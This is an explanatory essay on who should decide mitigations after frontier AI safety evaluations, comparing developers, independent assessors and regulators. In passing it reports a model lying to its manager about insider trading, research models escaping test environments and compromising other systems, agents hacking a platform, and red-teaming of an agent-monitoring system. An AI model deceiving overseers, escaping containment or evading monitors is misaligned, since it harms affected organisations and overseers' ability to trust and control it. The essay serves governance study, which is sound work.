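# Who should decide on mitigations after AI safety evaluations, and how assessments should inform those decisions

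## What has to be decided after an evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can stop it from doing. Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models and control their release, run evaluations before releasing a new model to the public. Government institutes and outside organisations run others. Evaluations produce findings, which are specific results that bear on risk. For example, a finding might be that the model can write working attack code for a known software flaw, or that a patient user can talk it out of a refusal. Someone still has to estimate how much harm could follow, decide whether to accept it, and choose what to change if not. People disagree about who should do this.

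Most evaluations measure one of three things. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do when a skilled person tries to get the best out of it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), lists methods ranging from automated question sets to "human uplift" studies, which compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get past a model's protections. When the AI Safety Institute (2024) tested models of the time, basic prompting broke their safeguards immediately. A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In a demonstration by the research group Apollo Research, a language model running a simulated stock portfolio traded on an illegal insider tip 70% of the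 time, and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. The choice of mitigation depends on the kind of result. A better filter on users' requests is a sensible response to the safeguard result, but it wouldn't address the insider trading, because nobody had requested it.

### From a finding to a response

Acting on an evaluation involves six steps: establish the finding, estimate the risk, judge whether the risk is acceptable, choose a mitigation (any measure that lowers the risk), check that the mitigation worked, and reopen the decision when the facts change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards and uses five stages, starting with planning, while developers tend to speak of two, one for capabilities and one for mitigations. Six steps are convenient here because a different body could take over the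 work at each one.

A hypothetical case illustrates the steps. A developer has trained a new model and plans to release it in a month. Its biology team asks volunteers with no laboratory training to plan work with a harmless microbe. The team chose this task because it requires some of the skills needed to grow a dangerous microbe. Half the volunteers have the model, and the other half have only a search engine. Those with the model write clearly better plans.

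Before anyone acts on this finding, the team has to establish that it is sound. It needs to check whether there were enough volunteers, whether the graders knew which plans came from which group, whether this was the version customers will get, and whether the testers had switched off its refusals. The team also has to justify using a harmless microbe. The AI Safety Institute uses such stand-ins because testing directly for the ability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, but it adds that evaluators then have to show that the stand-in is a fair one. A team will underestimate the model's ability if its prompts are clumsy, and overestimate it if it tunes those prompts on the same tasks it later scores. In the story, the team repeats the study with fresh volunteers and gets a similar result. It can now claim only that this version, with its refusals off, helps untrained people write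 better plans for this task than a search engine does.

The next step is to estimate the risk that better plans on paper will lead to an actual outbreak. The toxicology text *Risk Assessment*, at LibreTexts, defines a hazard as a substance's capability to cause harm, and a risk as the probability of that harm under particular conditions of exposure. Here the hazard is the model's skill. The risk depends on how many people would want to misuse it, whether they could get the materials, which part of the work usually defeats a beginner, and how many people would be hurt if one succeeded. Testing the model reveals very little of this. According to the AI Safety Institute, evaluation results cannot become assessments of risk without detailed modelling of the routes to harm, which often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might try. So the developer in the story consults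 a government institute. Its specialists reply that most beginners are stopped more by hands-on technique than by planning, and that nobody has measured how the model affects hands-on technique. They estimate a low probability of a very large harm, with wide uncertainty about both.

Further experiments cannot settle whether that risk is acceptable. The same model also helps students with their coursework and hospital laboratories with their backlog, so two people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether the help is worth the danger. Deciding that a risk is low enough to go ahead is called risk acceptance. Many developers try to make part of this decision in advance by publishing a safety framework, a policy that ties evaluation results to mitigations and release decisions. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger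 mitigations become compulsory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example close to the invented case: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological or similar weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

With a threshold, some of the judgement is made before the evaluation, when somebody chooses the level, but somebody still has to rule on results that fall near it. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to be over a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The developer in the story does the same. No outsider has to agree to such decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's risk acceptance before release.

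Now it has to choose a mitigation, and the range is wide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts its members' measures into five groups:

- removing dangerous material from the training data, or otherwise limiting what the model knows
- training the model to refuse harmful requests
- running automated filters over what users type and what the model answers
- controlling access, by verifying users, offering different tiers, or releasing in stages
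- helping outsiders defend themselves, for instance by sharing information and warnings

Blunter options include delaying the release, cancelling it, or withdrawing a model already in use. Ziosi and colleagues describe the order of preference that safety engineers follow in older industries: build safety into the product if possible, add guards if not, and rely on warnings last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the training data seems closest to building safety in, but it would mean training the model again, and much of what helps a person modify a pathogen also helps a person design a vaccine. With a month to go, the developer settles for a filter that blocks detailed questions about handling dangerous microbes, and gives unfiltered access to laboratories whose identity it has verified.

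Then the developer has to check that the filter works. Developers test mitigations both individually and in combination, because mitigations that work alone can fail together. In the story, testers find that the filter stops direct requests, but someone who splits the task into innocent-looking questions over a week still gets most of the help. The developer adds monitoring that follows an account over time, and the testers try again with much less success. Everyone then has to return to the question of whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues write that if it is still unacceptable, the developer adds more mitigations, halts deployment, or recalls what it has already released. If it is acceptable, the developer may set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a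 stated use. Safety cases come from industries with mature technology, and the same researchers warn that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so it may reassure people more than it should.

The release goes ahead, and four months later the developer connects the model to software that designs laboratory experiments and corrects them when they go wrong. This bears directly on hands-on technique, which the original study did not measure. The study's finding is still true of the version it tested, but people are no longer using that version. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should cover only the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined, and that checking should continue after release because one-off tests become outdated. Someone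 therefore needs to be responsible for noticing such changes and have the power to reopen the decision. Reopening it is now disruptive because customers have built products on the model, but it is still possible because the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people would have copies that no one could recall. In the story, the developer switches off the laboratory software for biology and starts a new study.

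### Assessment and management

Risk assessment is estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk management is choosing what to do about it, which means weighing costs, benefits and values. In the story, the volunteer study, the modelling of routes to harm and the attack on the filter were assessment, while accepting the risk and preferring a filter to a delay were management. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a National Research Council study of how American agencies handled dangerous chemicals, did much to make this distinction common. The two can overlap in practice. When the team decided how many volunteers were enough, it was also judging whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be the worse mistake.

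### Three possible decision-makers

The developer knows the most about the model. Its staff know how they trained it, what the next version will do, and which fixes would take a day and which would take a quarter. The Frontier Model Forum bases much of its position on this knowledge when it describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement for them. The developer wants to release the model because its revenue and competitive position depend on it, but it also wants to avoid helping to cause a disaster. Others can enforce its contracts and any statutes that apply, hold it liable in court after the fact, and, less firmly, hold it to a safety framework that it wrote and can rewrite.

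An assessor is whoever carries out an evaluation and interprets it. Assessors can be the developer's own team, but the serious candidates for independent authority are outside organisations and government institutes. These bring their own methods and experience of several companies' models, but their knowledge of any one model depends heavily on what its developer lets them see. Kalkar and colleagues describe a present market in which developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays, and what the public gets to read. One remedy is embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports two early trials by the evaluation group METR, the second jointly with Redwood Research. At Anthropic, one person spent three weeks attacking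 part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities nobody there had known about. At OpenAI, the investigators had six days on site and could not query the model whose behaviour they were investigating.

Assessors want to be right and to be known for being right. An outside organisation may also want to be invited back. Little constrains assessors beyond their contracts and reputations, and they do not bear the losses if a cautious verdict keeps a useful model off the market. Some do not want to make the decision. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for release decisions, and in its account of early lessons it judged the science too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe.

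A regulator is a public body with legal power over the developer, including the power to demand documents. It may have intelligence about who is planning attacks, but it probably knows less than the developer about how the model works. It wants to carry out the task its legislature gave it and avoid scandals, and a visible disaster causes a worse scandal than a delay to a useful product. Courts can overturn its decisions and elected politicians can change its powers, so people who never bought the product have some influence over the regulator. The strongest form of regulation is approval regulation, under which a company may not release a product until the regulator has reviewed the test evidence and agreed.

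### Why one body may not fit every step

The invented case suggests that "Who decides?" is several questions. Any competent laboratory could have run the volunteer study. Estimating the risk required knowledge of would-be attackers that a company is unlikely to have. Only the developer's engineers could design the filter quickly, but because they had designed it, they were poor judges of whether it worked. The decision to accept the residual risk affected many people who would never use the model and whom nobody consulted.

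Older industries do split the work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine American auditing regimes and divided each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Public involvement tended to be greater where the information was sensitive, the claims were costly to verify, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders stood to be harmed. These conditions fairly describe the biology case. The study did not measure which arrangements work best. Kalkar and colleagues separate the roles more firmly for AI. They call evaluators' findings "evidence, not verdicts" and say that regulators, courts, insurers and buyers should decide what follows from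 them.

When the work is split, every handover takes time and loses some context, and a developer that has to wait for three other bodies may fix a dangerous flaw later than one that can act on its own. Splitting the work also leaves the hardest questions open: who makes the final decision on accepting risk when the parties disagree, and whether the release goes ahead in the meantime.

The three main answers to who should decide on mitigations are the developer, independent assessors and a regulator. The case for the developer is that it understands the model best and can change it fastest. The case for giving independent assessors authority over the decision is that a company with a financial stake in a release is a poor judge of its own evidence. The case for letting a regulator stop a release is that the people who would be harmed can hold a public body to account in a way they cannot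 hold a company or its evaluators.

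## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

Anyone choosing a mitigation needs to know what each option would cost, how well it would work and what it would break. The developer's staff can usually find out by asking a colleague, and for some risks they hold nearly all the evidence. Several companies now watch for the point at which their models start to speed up AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that the company may judge whether it has reached that point partly from its own progress, since it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into such research than it does. An outsider could check Google's figures only if Google supplied them.

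A developer can also act on thin evidence, as companies did in 2025 when they strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) counts such precautions as part of the company's safety margin. A company can usually add safeguards to its own product without having to persuade anyone else first, whereas a public body that wanted to impose the same safeguards would have to give reasons and perhaps defend them in court.

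The developer also has to run the mitigations. An outside body could order it to install a filter, but the developer's engineers would still have to build the filter, tune it, and repair it each time users found a way around it. By then the order might describe the wrong filter. Google writes that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing its own mitigations, in light of the threats at that time.

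Leaving the decision with the developer also makes responsibility clearer. If a regulator chooses a filter and it fails, the developer can say that it followed instructions, and the regulator can say that it relied on what the developer told it. If the developer chooses, courts and customers know whom to hold responsible, which gives the developer a reason to choose well. This argument works better for harms that a company could pay for than for a disaster that would bankrupt it.

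### The duty-holder principle

British safety law offers a more developed version of this argument. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then head of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), complained that there was too much law, and that detailed rules and visiting inspectors had led people to think of safety as somebody else's business. The committee wanted the people who create the risks and those who work with them to have the main responsibility.

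Parliament took up much of this in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act requires an employer to protect its workers, and members of the public whom its business affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. A prosecuted employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Safety specialists call whoever carries such an obligation the duty holder. The duty holder must manage the risk and be able to show that it is doing so.

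Britain applies the principle strictly to nuclear power. A company needs a site licence to run a reactor, and the licence makes it responsible for its own safety case. The company may hire consultants to do the calculations, but it has to understand the safety case well enough to defend it and to run the plant within the limits set there. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the safety case but does not write it. If the regulator designed the cooling system, nobody independent would be left to check the design, and the company would have to take the plant's safety on trust.

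Under the duty-holder principle, an AI developer would choose the mitigations and write the argument that they are enough. But a nuclear licensee also has to convince the regulator, which can refuse permission to start a reactor and can order a running one to shut down. The principle is therefore a good argument for letting developers choose their own mitigations, but a much weaker one for letting them make the final decision on whether those mitigations are enough.

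AI developers have a looser duty. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This duty depends heavily on what the company chose to write in its framework, including who makes the decision.

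### Who decides inside four companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what the company will train or release. Afterwards they send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic does not wait for the next Risk Report to release a model, but it promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

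An important exception applies when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports allow Anthropic to declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. A second opinion is most useful in those circumstances, and the policy requires one.

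At OpenAI, one group advises on deployment and the company's leadership decides. The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The 2026 document keeps this arrangement and refers readers to the older one for the details, but it makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks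 for European purposes.

Google's framework is much vaguer. Before the public release of a model that has reached one of Google's capability thresholds, an "appropriate governance function" has to find the residual risk acceptable. For the more serious thresholds, the framework also requires a safety case. Google does not name the function or its members. In the framework's one-paragraph section on governance, the company says it has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities but does not list them. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the April 2026 update but calls this section thin.

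Amazon's document, from February 2025, is the oldest of the four. If a model exceeds a threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the company's chief security officer, its lawyers, and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leadership then reviews the mitigation plan, approves the mitigations, and makes what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision".

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Google (April 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) |
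|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the results | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" | Head of the model team, chief security officer, lawyers |
| Who recommends | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | The same unnamed function | Senior leadership |
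| Who can overrule | Board and Trust can withhold approval in marginal-risk cases | Board committee can delay a release | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the board does | Otherwise learns of the decision afterwards; approves changes to the policy | Oversees decisions through its committee | Not stated for releases; unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | Not stated |

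None of these documents gives a regulator or an outside assessor a veto. OpenAI's committee looks like the strongest formal check, because it can stop an ordinary release that the executives want, though its usefulness depends on what the executives bring to it. Anthropic gives its board less to do before an ordinary release but promises to publish more of the reasoning. Google and Amazon disclose the least. Both may have careful procedures that they haven't described, but outsiders would have little information for working out who was responsible for a bad decision.

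### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent evidence for trusting a developer comes from April 2026, when Anthropic concluded that the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far beyond that of earlier models and decided against a general release. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

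Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much more useful in practice for finding them. The danger was therefore real but its size was debatable, and the developer restricted the model without waiting for that question to be settled.

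The choice of mitigation also counts in Anthropic's favour. A body that could only approve or refuse might have allowed a general release or kept the model from people who could use it for defence. Anthropic gave defenders access first, then released a comparable model with new safeguards about two months later. A developer with discretion can also respond to dangers that nobody thought to put in the rules. Anthropic was responding to the danger of hacking, which its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* barely covers. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and there is no separate threshold for hacking.

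For the same reason, though, Anthropic could have released the model without breaking any hacking threshold in that policy. Its restraint probably cost it sales, but it also drew attention to how capable the model was and let the company choose which organisations got the advantage. One case is also not enough to show how often developers behave like this. The public hears about it when a company announces that it is holding a model back, but may never find out that another company saw a similar result, talked itself out of worrying and released its model.

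Anthropic is not a typical developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. A rule that leaves the decision with the developer would apply to every developer, including those three.

### The conflict of interest

At all four companies, the people who make the ordinary release decision work for a business that gains from releasing. Anthropic acknowledges this tension when explaining why it publishes goals for its safety work, writing that such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The tension matters even if everyone is honest, because many results are ambiguous. A manager who has promised customers a model by the end of the month may find a small study unconvincing if it points to danger and good enough if it doesn't.

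The company also controls the people who produce the evidence. According to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The company was preparing to go public at the time, and its AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The new arrangement may work as well as the old one, since other groups took over the team's duties. But OpenAI could make the change on its own, so it is hard to see such a team as an independent check.

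Developers reply that they have built checks on their decisions into their own structure. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer has to reach at least one member of the board. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's directors are legally required to consider only its mission of benefiting humanity when they make decisions about safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring. The group says the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this concession before they allowed the restructuring.

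These measures have substance, and the obligation on OpenAI's directors is probably the most substantial because state officials negotiated it. But it applies to directors, while the *Preparedness Framework* leaves the ordinary decision to the company's leadership. Anonymous reporting helps if an employee notices that the company has broken its policy, but it is less useful if the company has followed the policy and made a judgement that a disinterested person would not have made.

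Developers also point to the outsiders they already invite in. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the industry body sets out what it thinks outside assessors are for:

- **Confirmation:** checking the developer's work, by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision.
- **Robustness:** testing the same safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses, including attempts to break the safeguards.
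- **Supplementation:** providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in classified subjects.

Having an outsider repeat a developer's tests could catch serious mistakes, for example when the developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research. The Forum writes that repetition often exposes errors in the original testing, or shows that a model reacts strongly to small changes in the wording of a prompt. It also gives practical reasons for keeping outsiders in a supporting role. Few organisations can do this work, they have no common technical standards, and a full repetition is expensive and may require access to company secrets. The Forum speaks for the developers, but a shortage of competent assessors would be a problem for anybody who wanted to give assessors more authority.

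Still, under this arrangement the developer decides when to consult outsiders and how much they may examine. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek their input. The protection this offers depends on whether developers act on unwelcome advice, and their records of doing so vary a good deal.

### What the promises are worth

If the developer is to decide, outsiders need to be able to predict what it will do and check afterwards whether it did it. A safety framework is supposed to make this possible. Stelling and colleagues, then all at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

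These percentages reflect what companies had written rather than what they did, and a company could manage its risks well and write little about it. The researchers checked mainly whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scoring involved judgement, and some of the researchers had contributed to the earlier work that the standard came from. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

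A comparison within the industry avoids some of these problems. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best scores combined would have reached 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because governance can borrow from other industries, while some of the analysis of AI risk still has to be developed. Naming a final decision-maker requires no new science, yet it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the elements present in all twelve policies, but many of the companies leave out what an outsider would need to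 hold anyone to account.

A company can rewrite its own safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported another outside review's finding that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

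Anthropic retreated publicly, and its changelog records the steps. In October 2024 the company said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and some later changes fit that description. An April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, and a July update required the company to disclose when it had removed material from the public version. But the July update also narrowed the group entitled to read the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

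Developers' most serious reply is Anthropic's reason for dropping the unilateral commitment, which is that the danger to the public comes from all the companies together. If a careful developer stops to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short.

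This is a reasonable defence of one company's choice, but it weakens the case for leaving the decision with developers. If Anthropic would adopt stronger mitigations without competition from its rivals, those rivals are partly making the decision. Google's framework has a similar weakness. When Google judges whether a residual risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. Each company that reasons this way and releases a poorly protected model gives the next one a better excuse to do the same. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry as a result, without any company deciding that they should.

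Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. Its current policy gives outside reviewers much less power. It requires an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They are free to criticise the company, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the reviewers see it.

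## The case for giving independent assessors authority

Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their criticism of a Risk Report, but they cannot hold up a release. An assessor could have considerably more power. In the weakest role, an assessor reports facts, such as that a filter stopped direct requests but failed against questions spread over a week. With a little more authority, it could recommend a response, such as monitoring accounts over time. It could also certify the model, which means stating publicly that it meets some standard. If a law, an insurer or a large customer requires certification, an assessor that withholds it has something close to a veto.

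Requiring a certificate before release shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to satisfy the assessor first. If assessors can only report, they have to find a danger before anyone expects the developer to act, and the release goes ahead if they run out of time. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects that this leaves the public to prove that a system is dangerous. The drawback of requiring a certificate is that a slow assessor could keep a useful model off the market without finding anything wrong with it.

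The main reason to give independent assessors this authority is that the companies have a conflict of interest. Another is that the public has very little to rely on besides what the companies report. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for recently disclosing that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems, but he points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this.

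The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for US federal agencies to give neutral technical judgements. It proposes that accredited private assessors do the checking, with the government overseeing them instead of doing it itself.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) offer one of the most detailed plans for how such organisations might work. Their plan requires several new bodies to ensure that nobody both makes the rules and checks their own compliance.

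A designation body, which could be a government agency or a non-profit, would license the assessors but not carry out evaluations itself. Each licence would cover particular kinds of work, so a licence to assess AI tutors would not automatically extend to hacking tools. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from developers, invite bids and choose the assessor. The developer could object that the chosen assessor had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a friendlier one.

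Before testing began, the assessor would record a plan setting out the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A developer that refused to provide some of that evidence would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the developer still did not provide the evidence, the assessor could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. This rule is valuable because a developer might otherwise get a better result by withholding evidence.

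When the assessor found a serious deficiency, it would describe the problem and specify what evidence would show that the developer had fixed it. The developer would choose the fix, and the assessor would then test again and check whether the fix had caused new problems. In the earlier biology case, after the developer added monitoring, the assessor would retry the split-up questions and check whether the monitoring now locked out hospital laboratories. If the developer disputed a finding on technical grounds, other licensed assessors who had no part in the original work would give a second opinion. Unresolved problems would stay on the record.

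Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different amounts of detail:

- The developer and the designation body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court where the findings called for corrective action.
- A company that had built a product on the model would get the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's secrets.
- Policymakers and the bodies that write standards would get anonymous results pooled from many evaluations.
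- The public would get a statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limitations.

The people exposed to the risk would therefore see the least. This is uncomfortable but hard to avoid, because a full public report on a weak filter would also help anyone trying to get around it.

Under this plan, assessors would have a lot of authority over the evidence. They would decide what to test and whether a repair had worked, and the developer could not suppress their findings. But they would not decide whether to approve a release. In a country where no regulator could stop a release, a developer could go ahead despite a serious deficiency on its record, at the risk of losing customers or being sued.

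Many of the bodies involved do not yet exist, and the plan might also be too slow. The same researchers note that leading companies release models about two months apart on average. The bidding, testing, repair, retesting and any second opinion would have to fit into that time, or the assessor would often report on a model its developer had already replaced.

### Frontier AI auditing

Anyone who relies on an assessor's conclusion also needs to know how much work went into it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, using non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one product can miss dangers elsewhere. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but store the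 model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

They describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with a small amount of internal information | Standard tests revealed no glaring problems | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; practices that differ from the paperwork; anything concealed |
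| 2. Moderate | Spends months or more with deeper access, interviews staff, reads decision records and repeats some of the company's tests | The company followed its stated practices in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and the right to examine any decision | Major concealment or corner-cutting would probably have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
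| 4. Very high | Verifies continuously, down to the hardware, using several independent teams and surprise inspections | The claims hold even if the company tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible without further research. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

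At the lower levels, an audit can give a much better reason to stop a release than to allow one. If an auditor gets the model to produce a working attack, the model has a problem, however short the audit was. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the auditor may have needed more time or a better method. It would therefore be reasonable to require developers to answer a level 1 auditor's objections, but rash to treat a lack of objections as approval to release the model.

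The researchers want each certificate to lapse when the model version, its safeguards or the form of release changes materially. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to hold this against it, as financial auditors do. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, which could take away their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one the United States created for company accounts after the Enron scandal.

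These powers would give auditors leverage only if somebody required an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to demand one before buying AI services for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and they expect insurers and business customers to add pressure. But they acknowledge that this pressure may not reach every developer. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, puts little emphasis on selling to businesses or releasing products. A general legal duty to be audited would cover those developers too, and Illinois has enacted one for large developers that starts in 2028.

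Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models. They know the practical difficulties well, but their organisations could gain from a rule that increased demand for audits.

An audit can also make a company look respectable without changing how it behaves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It points to New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit of its chatbot while running its riskiest model internally, where the auditor had no right to inspect it.

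### Why an assessor may not want a veto

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the best access and expertise of any outside assessor, but it has declined to certify models. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* states that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a particular model as safe. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a supporting role, in which AISI's findings help companies consider the risks when they make deployment decisions.

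The AI Safety Institute's stated reason is that the science is too young. In its early lessons, it wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Assessors also use different tests. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected to the lack of common standards between the British institute and its American counterpart. If both institutes had a veto, a model might pass one's tests and fail the other's because their methods differ.

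Better science would weaken this objection, but there are other reasons to refuse assessors a veto, including the risk that developers would share less with them. The AI Safety Institute wants a version of the model without its refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular conversations with the staff who know the model best. A law could compel a developer to provide the model, but it could hardly make an engineer volunteer her long-standing worry about a particular filter. If the assessor could block the release, any such remark might lead it to do so, and the company's lawyers would probably advise her to answer only the questions she was asked.

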